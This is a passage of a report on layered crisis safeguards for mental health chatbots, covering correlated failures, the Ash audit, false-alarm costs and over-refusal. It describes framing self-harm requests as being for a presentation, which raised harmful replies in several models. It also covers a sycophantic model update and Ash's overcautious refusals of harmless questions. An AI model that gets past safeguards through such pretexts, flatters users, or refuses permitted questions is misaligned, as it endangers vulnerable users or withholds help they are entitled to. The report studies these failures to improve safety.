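A much weaker layer can be just as useful if it fails for unrelated reasons. If it misses half of all cases, independently of the first layer, the two together would miss 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%. Repairing the shared weakness in just one of the two original layers would help far more, because that layer would then catch the 5% of cases that the weakness makes both miss, and only about 0.3% would get past both. In the Swiss cheese model, plugging a hole means repairing a weakness like this, and adding a slice means adding a layer. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, asked 85 professionals who said they knew the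 model well how to make health care safer in its terms. Of these, 89% chose plugging a hole and 32% chose adding a slice (they could choose both).

### Programs that failed together

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single flaw or event disables several safeguards. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) mention an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration affected all three redundant parts of a system.

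Their own experiment was about software. Some engineers had proposed having separate teams write the same program, then running all the versions at once and accepting the majority's answer. This makes the system much more reliable if the versions fail independently. Builders of safety-critical systems were already relying on similar ideas. The Airbus A310, for example, used two programs to control its slats and flaps.

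To test the assumption, researchers asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine to write 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Once a program had passed 200 test cases, the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

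Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, about ten times as often as they would have if their failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

Some students made the same mistakes in geometry. For instance, more than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The shared faults that the researchers analyzed all involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. The researchers suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that ordinary testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

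The second explanation is worrying for chatbots because, as developers fix each layer's obvious failures, the remaining failures may increasingly be hard cases where every layer fails.

The experiment covered one fairly small program, and Knight and Leveson didn't conclude that writing several versions is useless. Some supporters of the method criticized the study, and the researchers answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had misdescribed it.

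### Shared weaknesses in AI safety methods

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask a similar question about seven methods for making AI systems safe, comparing them against seven conditions that might make a method fail. Three of the methods are cheap to add to current models: training on human ratings, training on ratings from another model, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Five of the conditions threaten all three of these methods, and a sixth threatens the last two but not the first.

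The layers could fail together if, for example, judging an answer is about as hard as writing one. This may already be true of crisis replies, because clinicians often disagree about which ones are good. If so, replacing human raters with a model wouldn't avoid the problem.

The comparison is based on argument, not tests, and concerns catastrophic risks from very capable systems. It leaves out monitoring and other external guardrails, so it can't show how much they share the weaknesses of training. But it suggests that adding a second training method may give a developer much less protection than two layers would seem to offer. Dung and Mai recommend prioritizing methods whose failures are least correlated with those of the leading methods, often even over methods that fail less frequently.

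### What could defeat several layers at once

A developer may write one definition of risk and use it for the training, the filter and the test. OpenAI uses the same guides to train its model and to score it. In their study of the mental health chatbot Ash, Stamatis and colleagues used a language model to find conversations with signs of suicide or self-harm. The model's instructions exclude philosophical questions about the point of existence. Most people who ask such questions are not in danger, so the exclusion is reasonable. But Mathias Habib's conversations before March 30 were largely of this kind, according to his family. If the chatbot and its classifier also excluded such conversations, neither would respond to the risk, and a test with the same exclusion would not record a failure.

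The layers may also run on related language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at questions that two models both got wrong. Two related models from Meta gave the same wrong answer on 97% of these questions. A model from Google and one from Writer did so on more than 99%, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often. Choosing a classifier from another company may therefore help less than expected, and the problem could grow as models improve.

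*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models' legal knowledge and found that those that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. With crisis safeguards, however, the user usually sees a hotline if either the classifier or the chatbot responds, so the share of questions that every model got wrong is more relevant. That share was only 1.6%, compared with 9.5% for the best model alone.

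That 1.6% is still far higher than it would be if the models failed independently. Fifteen independent models that were each right only 70% of the time would all fail on about one question in 70 million. But these are exam questions, where many models can pick the same plausible wrong option, and failures in crisis conversations may be more or less correlated.

Using related models can also make the tests miss dangerous answers. In one of their tests of whether users can talk a chatbot out of its safety rules, Stamatis and colleagues used GPT-4o both as the judge and as one of the models tested. If GPT-4o misclassifies a certain kind of dangerous answer as safe, it might both write that answer and pass it.

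Indirect language is probably the most common shared weakness. Detectors struggle to recognize passive wishes to die, and GPT-5.5 did worse in MIRROR-Eval before the simulated user had a plan, though Grok and the companion apps did not. A vague message can therefore get past a classifier and draw a worse reply from some chatbots.

A fictional or academic pretext works on many models, but it won't necessarily get past a classifier too. When Stamatis and colleagues said that a request about self-harm was for a presentation, harmful replies became more common in six of the seven models they compared. For Moonshot's Kimi K2, they rose from 12.7% to 58.1%. Some of the increase may have come from asking again. A classifier can flag the subject whatever the stated purpose, as Anthropic's does with fiction about suicide. Both layers share the weakness only if the developer sets up the classifier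 to make the same allowances as the chatbot.

Long conversations can also weaken both layers, though Sword's classifier held up in its fairly short tests. Even weakened layers can help each other. In *MultiTurnPSB*, a classifier that had become unreliable by the fourth turn still prevented most of the model's unsafe replies.

The last common cause is the company's commercial interest, which can affect every safeguard it controls. With its sycophantic update of April 2025, OpenAI gave too much weight to what users enjoy in the training, the trial and the release decision, so none of them stopped the update. This is only one incident, and OpenAI describes it as a mistake. But a company that wants to avoid annoying its users could also raise a classifier's threshold and make a break reminder easy to dismiss.

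Dung and Mai call the burden of making a system safe a "safety tax", and argue that developers are less likely to accept a higher one. In their comparison, the methods with the lowest tax also share the most weaknesses. A company that chooses safeguards for their low tax may therefore end up with several that fail together.

### What the Ash audit found

Slingshot AI, the company behind Ash, has published some of the best evidence on two layers in real use. Ash's chatbot is trained to recognize signs of suicide and self-harm and to offer crisis resources. A separate classifier reads only the user's messages, not the chatbot's replies or internal state. When the classifier finds a possible risk, a language model checks it. If that model agrees, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors the chatbot more closely for up to five turns.

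Stamatis and colleagues took a random sample of 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share their data for research. The judge read each conversation four times. In September, a conversation counted if the judge flagged it at least once. This produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep up with, so in December the researchers required at least three flags. They then sent psychologists the conversations that the judge had flagged but the classifier had missed.

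| | September 2025 | December 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the sample | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Judge flagged | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Classifier had also caught | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Psychologists reviewed | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Psychologists confirmed risk | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Chatbot gave crisis resources in confirmed cases | 42 | 35 | 77 |

The chatbot gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier had missed. If it had shared all of the classifier's weaknesses, it would have missed all 80, so this is good evidence that a second layer can help. It also supports the critics' emphasis on the model, because the trained chatbot caught most of the cases that the external guardrail missed.

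One user had explained a private code to the chatbot, in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts and colors showed the level of danger. Later the user wrote only in the code. The classifier didn't respond to those messages because they didn't explicitly mention suicide or self-harm. The chatbot interpreted them correctly and offered crisis resources, presumably by drawing on the earlier explanation. The two layers used different information, so they failed on different messages.

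The three cases where both layers failed are less alarming than they sound. All involved self-harm rather than suicide. One depended on an ambiguous abbreviation at the end of the conversation. In another, the chatbot got the user to promise to contact someone but named no hotline. In the third, the user said afterward that the urge to self-harm had gone away. Only the first seems to be a case where both layers failed because of unclear language.

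### Why the audit can't measure correlation

The layers fail together if the chatbot fails more often when the classifier misses a case than when it catches one. The audit gives the chatbot's failure rate only for missed cases, 3 in 80 (3.8%), because the psychologists didn't routinely check the 456 conversations that the classifier had caught.

The published figures are consistent with layers that tend to fail together and with layers that complement each other. Suppose all 456 involved real risk. If the chatbot failed to give resources in two of them (0.4%), its failure rate would be more than eight times as high where the classifier also failed as in these 456, which would strongly suggest correlation. If it failed in 46 of them (10%), its failure rate would be lower where the classifier also failed, and the two layers would complement each other better than independent ones.

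Psychologists also reviewed 600 random conversations without seeing the judge's or classifier's decisions. This sample could include cases that the classifier had caught, but the psychologists found risk in only six conversations. The chatbot gave resources in all six, but with so few cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as 46%.

Two of the study's headline figures sound more reassuring than they should. The first is a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 in 800, but those 800 include the 456 conversations that the classifier had caught and 264 in which the psychologists found no risk. The second is an upper limit of 0.5% on the share of all conversations where both layers fail. Only 1% of the random conversations involved risk, so the product could stay within that limit and still fail half the people who needed help, though the 77 successes make such a bad result unlikely.

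The audit also checked only whether the user received crisis resources. It would have passed a reply that named a hotline and agreed that life was hopeless, and it counted the conversation after which the user felt better as a failure. Stamatis and colleagues themselves warn that judging safety by whether hotline text appears can mislead. Ash's maker also ran the study on its own chatbot, which it had built for mental health, so another company's general assistant might do much worse at catching what its classifier misses.

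### Designing layers that fail separately

Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers make their backups different on purpose. They look for failures that several parts could share, and change the design to remove them or make them less likely. A chatbot developer could do the same by going through past failures and asking why each layer missed them.

A developer can make the layers less likely to fail together by giving them different information. One classifier could read the whole conversation, so that it can interpret references to earlier messages. Another could read only the latest exchange, so that weeks of friendly agreement can't influence it. A third could check only the chatbot's replies, as Mila's does. The developer could also use models that make different mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) groups language models by how similar their wrong answers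 are. If a developer grouped models in a similar way using crisis conversations, they could choose a classifier from a different group than the chatbot.

The choice of training examples also affects whether the layers fail together. If a developer retrains the chatbot mainly on conversations that the classifier flagged, the chatbot learns most about the cases the classifier already catches. Training it on the classifier's confirmed misses would do more to keep the two from failing on the same cases.

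Some layers, such as a timer or a parent who notices that a teenager has stopped sleeping, don't depend on reading the conversation. They miss a lot, but for different reasons than layers that read it. An outside body could reduce the effect of commercial interests by defining risk for the tests or deciding how sensitive the classifier should be.

Whatever the design, the developer should measure the correlation between the layers' failures rather than assume it is low. Clinicians would first have to find conversations with real risk without relying on any of the safeguards, for example through random samples and reports from families. The developer would then replay each conversation up to the first sign of danger and record how every layer responds, including those that would normally stay inactive because another had already acted. With 1,000 such cases and two layers that each miss 10%,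 about 10 joint misses would be expected if the layers failed independently. If both missed 5% of cases for a shared reason, there would be about 53, so the difference would be easy to see.

Testing whether layers fail independently is harder in aviation, where failures have to be extremely rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence under that requirement. Chatbot safeguards fail often enough to make the measurement practical, but finding the cases is difficult. At the rate in Ash's random sample, clinicians would have to read about 100,000 conversations to find 1,000 cases.

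Slingshot could get a first estimate with much less work. Its psychologists have already reviewed 344 conversations that the classifier missed, and would need to read the 456 it caught.

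## What do wrong or clumsy interventions cost?

Each added guardrail may catch people the others miss, but it also interrupts some who were never in danger. Retraining can cause a similar problem if it makes the model evasive with everyone. Some users, clinicians and advocates of privacy or adult autonomy therefore worry about both kinds of fix.

*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with six people who used chatbots for mental health support and ten mental health professionals. One user mentioned to a chatbot that a single drink now made him tired, which hadn't happened when he was young. It replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He felt that the system was no longer on his side and wondered what would happen to the information he had given it. Another user avoided the 988 crisis line because she feared it would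 track her location or send the police.

The autonomy objection is that adults have many ordinary reasons to talk about death or despair and should be able to choose which model they talk to. But users don't always endorse later what they wanted in the moment. A third user was angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but afterward said it had done the right thing.

### How people receive refusals and referrals

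There is little evidence that refusals cause serious harm. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) coins the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the injury a scripted refusal may do to someone who has just opened up. The idea is plausible, but the paper supports it with a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how often such harm occurs.

Tang and colleagues surveyed 32 users and 21 professionals, who rated the psychological impact of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Users averaged 3.64 and professionals 4.07, both close to the midpoint of 4. However, the users' ratings varied widely, and an average near neutral can hide a few people whom a refusal hurt badly. Only 13 of the users had met a refusal themselves, so most participants were judging other people's experiences. The scenarios came from news reports and Reddit, where bad experiences are overrepresented.

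Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used chatbots for emotional support. About half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. Most participants (81%) had received generic or repetitive replies, and those who received more of them reported more bad outcomes afterward (a correlation of 0.37, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlation for sycophancy was similar, at 0.39. Both figures adjust for distress and for how much people used chatbots. Replacing flattery with a script may therefore help little, although a survey that relies on people's memories can't show that either kind of reply caused the bad outcomes.

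Referrals to professional or crisis support had no detectable link with whether people contacted a professional. However, people who received more suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer had higher odds of contacting someone they trusted (odds ratio 2.0).

In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues asked 53 people about a time they had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterward, even when the chatbot had kept recommending one. One person found the repeated advice frustrating and went to sleep. But 60% took a step that clinicians would encourage, such as trying a coping exercise, seeking professional care or talking to someone close to them, and 79% were satisfied with the conversation. These figures probably overstate how well chatbots do, because the survey couldn't include anyone who had died and may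 have attracted people who liked using chatbots.

### The protests over routing and GPT-4o

When OpenAI began routing sensitive messages to other models in September 2025, users objected within days. Turley explained the router in response to their "strong reactions", and Willison reproduces the explanation. In *Emotional Harm Through AI*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user blames safety filters for a similar change. The chatbot's tone went flat without explanation, and the user spent about three days trying to find out why. The user compares the experience to abandonment and past abusive relationships.

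*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) examines 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026, sorted by subject using a language model. Roughly 8% of the posts with interpretable content were mainly about routing, safety mechanisms or other changes to the model's behavior. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship, 29% cited users' rights or fair treatment, and 28% said nothing else was equivalent.

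The posts came from 6,270 accounts, fewer than 1% of the roughly 900,000 people who may still have been using GPT-4o when OpenAI retired it. People content with the change had little reason to use the hashtag. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) has the same limitation because it draws on 1,482 English-language posts with that hashtag from nine days in August 2025. Both studies record what protesters said but don't measure how their health changed after they lost the model.

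A model can feel cold to users and still be safer. Austin Gordon allegedly found GPT-5 cold and died after going back to GPT-4o. Other users may have nobody else to turn to. A disabled woman told Tang and colleagues that losing ChatGPT wouldn't give her a social life and would leave her "more alone and more sad". OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before it retired GPT-4o. Longer notice would have given people like her more time to adjust, but it would also have kept a model with known faults in use.

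### Which mistakes are easier to find?

A guardrail's false alarm usually leaves a record. The developer can count the crisis banners, ask clinicians to check a sample, and raise the threshold the same day. Excess caution in a retrained model is harder to find because it may consist of slightly vaguer answers across millions of conversations, with no event to count.

One of the people Tang and colleagues interviewed noticed this difference too. She preferred blunt refusals because she could tell that something had triggered the system, whereas a gentle change of subject was "camouflaged" in what looked like an ordinary reply. But some guardrails are just as hard for users to see. When ChatGPT's router switched models, ChatGPT told users which one was answering only if they asked, though OpenAI could still count every switch.

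Even a direct test of a new model's manner can be hard to interpret. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) examined the protesters' claim that newer models had lost their empathy. They ran GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini through 14 scripted emotional conversations, five times each, and an automated judge scored every reply from 1 to 10.

| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
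|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognizing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Safety of advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance. The newer models recognized crises better, most clearly in a conversation with a minor who was self-harming. GPT-4o scored 3.6 in the early turns of that conversation, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. But the newer models were also more likely to give advice that should come from a professional, a problem that a developer worried only about excess caution would not have looked for. In a conversation about panic attacks, the score for safe advice fell from 9.68 with GPT-4o to 7.64 with GPT-5-mini.

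The protesters could still be right that something was lost. Empathy scores were close to 9, which left little room for a difference in warmth to show, and the study used Keeman and Keeman's own product as the judge. OpenAI also directed GPT-4o's remaining users to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which the study didn't test.

### Is Ash safe or overcautious?

Over-refusal means declining or deflecting a request the chatbot could have answered safely. The mental health chatbot Ash may over-refuse. Stamatis and colleagues asked Ash and six general-purpose models 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each, and counted how often each model answered directly. Clinicians had rated the questions by risk. The middle column gives the range for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

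| Risk of the question | Ash | GPT-5 models | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 5% | 100% | 53% |
| Low | 27% | 89–93% | 65% |
| Medium | 18% | 62–69% | 13% |
| High | 0% | 34–79% | 0% |
| Very high | 0% | 0–14% | 0% |

Ash's caution looks sensible for the high-risk questions, 79% of which GPT-5.1 answered directly. It is harder to defend for a question such as how many Americans die by suicide each year. Ash answered the safest questions less often than the medium-risk ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if it were adjusting to risk. Gemini answered about half of the safest questions and none of the high-risk ones, so a model can avoid dangerous questions and still answer harmless ones.

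Only nine of the 30 questions were in the two lowest categories, so Ash's handling of one or two of them could change the result. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that Ash's low rate could reflect "indiscriminate avoidance", and they recommend that clinicians grade the replies.

Someone who asks about suicide statistics in a mental health app is probably more likely to be at risk than a student who asks ChatGPT. A therapist might well ask what prompted the question, but asking the student that instead of answering would be over-refusal. A chatbot could serve both people by giving the statistics and then asking why they want to know.

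Ash ran without its classifier and banner in this test, so the avoidance came from its training. A safety test that counts only harmful replies would never reveal this avoidance, because a model that never answers gets a perfect score.

### What clinicians recommend instead

According to *Risk and Refusal* (2026), suicide-prevention guidance emphasizes acknowledging a person's distress, staying engaged and connecting them with support. A chatbot that gives a scripted refusal and a phone number attempts only the last of these.

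A professional whom Tang and colleagues interviewed said she assesses clients by asking whether they have a plan, have the means to carry it out and have tried before. She may also ask them to rate their intent from one to five, and higher ratings call for more intervention. If a user writes that nobody would miss her, a chatbot following this approach would acknowledge how painful that sounds and ask directly whether she is thinking about suicide. Her answer would help determine how urgently to involve another person.

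Ajmani and colleagues recommend handling the handover with "bridge conversations" that prepare the person to accept human help. The chatbot might ask who she could be with tomorrow, then help her practice what to say. Varadarajan and colleagues warn against assuming that a particular relative is safe to approach. Another professional suggested asking which of two crisis services she would rather use, because choosing reminds her that she has some control.

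*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) sets out a test in which a simulated user mentions suicidal thoughts, declines the first referral, asks to change the subject and then sends ten lines about medieval history. Ideally, the chatbot would change the subject as the user asked while still taking the earlier mention of suicidal thoughts into account.

Users' preferences are fairly close to the clinicians' advice. Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rank six replies to someone who says they are thinking about killing themselves. The favorite reply acknowledged the person and then showed standard crisis resources. Participants were divided on immediate connection to a human, which 22% ranked first and 25% ranked last.

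The researchers also scored how strongly people preferred resources or a handover to further conversation, with zero meaning no preference. The average was 1.30 among people without recent suicidal thoughts and 0.07 among those with at least two signs of high risk. The people most likely to need a handover were therefore the least keen on one, though on average they were indifferent rather than opposed. Some had practical fears. One participant worried that going into the hospital would leave a husband who had Alzheimer's with nobody to look after him.

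Clinicians don't all think a chatbot should keep talking with someone in crisis. The professionals in Tang and colleagues' study generally supported referring people to human care and considered a chatbot's replies too unpredictable in a crisis, though one said that giving only a crisis number could feel as if the AI were "hanging up on them". Staying in the conversation helps only if the model is good at it, so the alternative to refusal that some clinicians favor depends on retraining.

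### How many false alarms is one crisis worth?

Developers can reply that missing a crisis is far worse than annoying many users. Most people would agree, but a developer who sets a threshold has to decide how many users. Let *B* be the average good done by responding to a real case, and *C* the average harm of a false alarm. Responding to flags does more good than harm as long as

false alarms per real case < *B*/*C*.

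The hypothetical classifier described earlier produced about seven false alarms for every real case. If responding to a real case does 100 times as much good as an unnecessary banner does harm, the developer should show the banner. At that ratio, the developer should accept up to 100 false alarms per real case, even though only about 1% of alarms would then be correct.

The average can mislead when a developer is choosing between thresholds. In the same example, the stricter setting found 75 real cases per 100,000 users, with 50 false alarms, and the looser one found 135, with about 1,000. Loosening the threshold therefore adds 60 real cases and about 950 false alarms, or about 16 false alarms for each additional case. The developer should compare that figure, rather than the average of seven, with *B*/*C*.

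If 0.15% of users are in crisis, there are about 666 others for each of them. Anyone willing to accept more than 666 false alarms per case should therefore skip the classifier and show the banner to everyone all the time. But people would soon stop reading it, including those who needed it, so *B* would shrink as false alarms became more common.

In practice, staff time may limit how many false alarms a service can handle. In the audit of Ash, the workload proved too much for the clinicians in September, when there were about five false alarms for every real case they confirmed. Under the stricter December rule, there was about one. That rule would still have caught all three September conversations in which both of Ash's safeguards had failed.

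The acceptable number of false alarms also depends on what the flag triggers. Suppose responding to a correct flag prevents a death once in 1,000 cases, and there are seven false alarms for every correct flag. There would then be about 7,000 unnecessary interventions for each life saved. Most people would accept that many unneeded banners to save a life, but far fewer would accept that many unneeded police visits.

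False alarms can also cause misses. Someone who gets a scripted reply to a sad remark may say nothing when she is later in real danger. If that happened to 1% of the 1,000 people whom the looser setting wrongly flags, 10 later crises would go unmentioned for every 135 that the setting found. Complaints about clumsy interventions may therefore point to a safety problem, even when the immediate harm is only annoyance.
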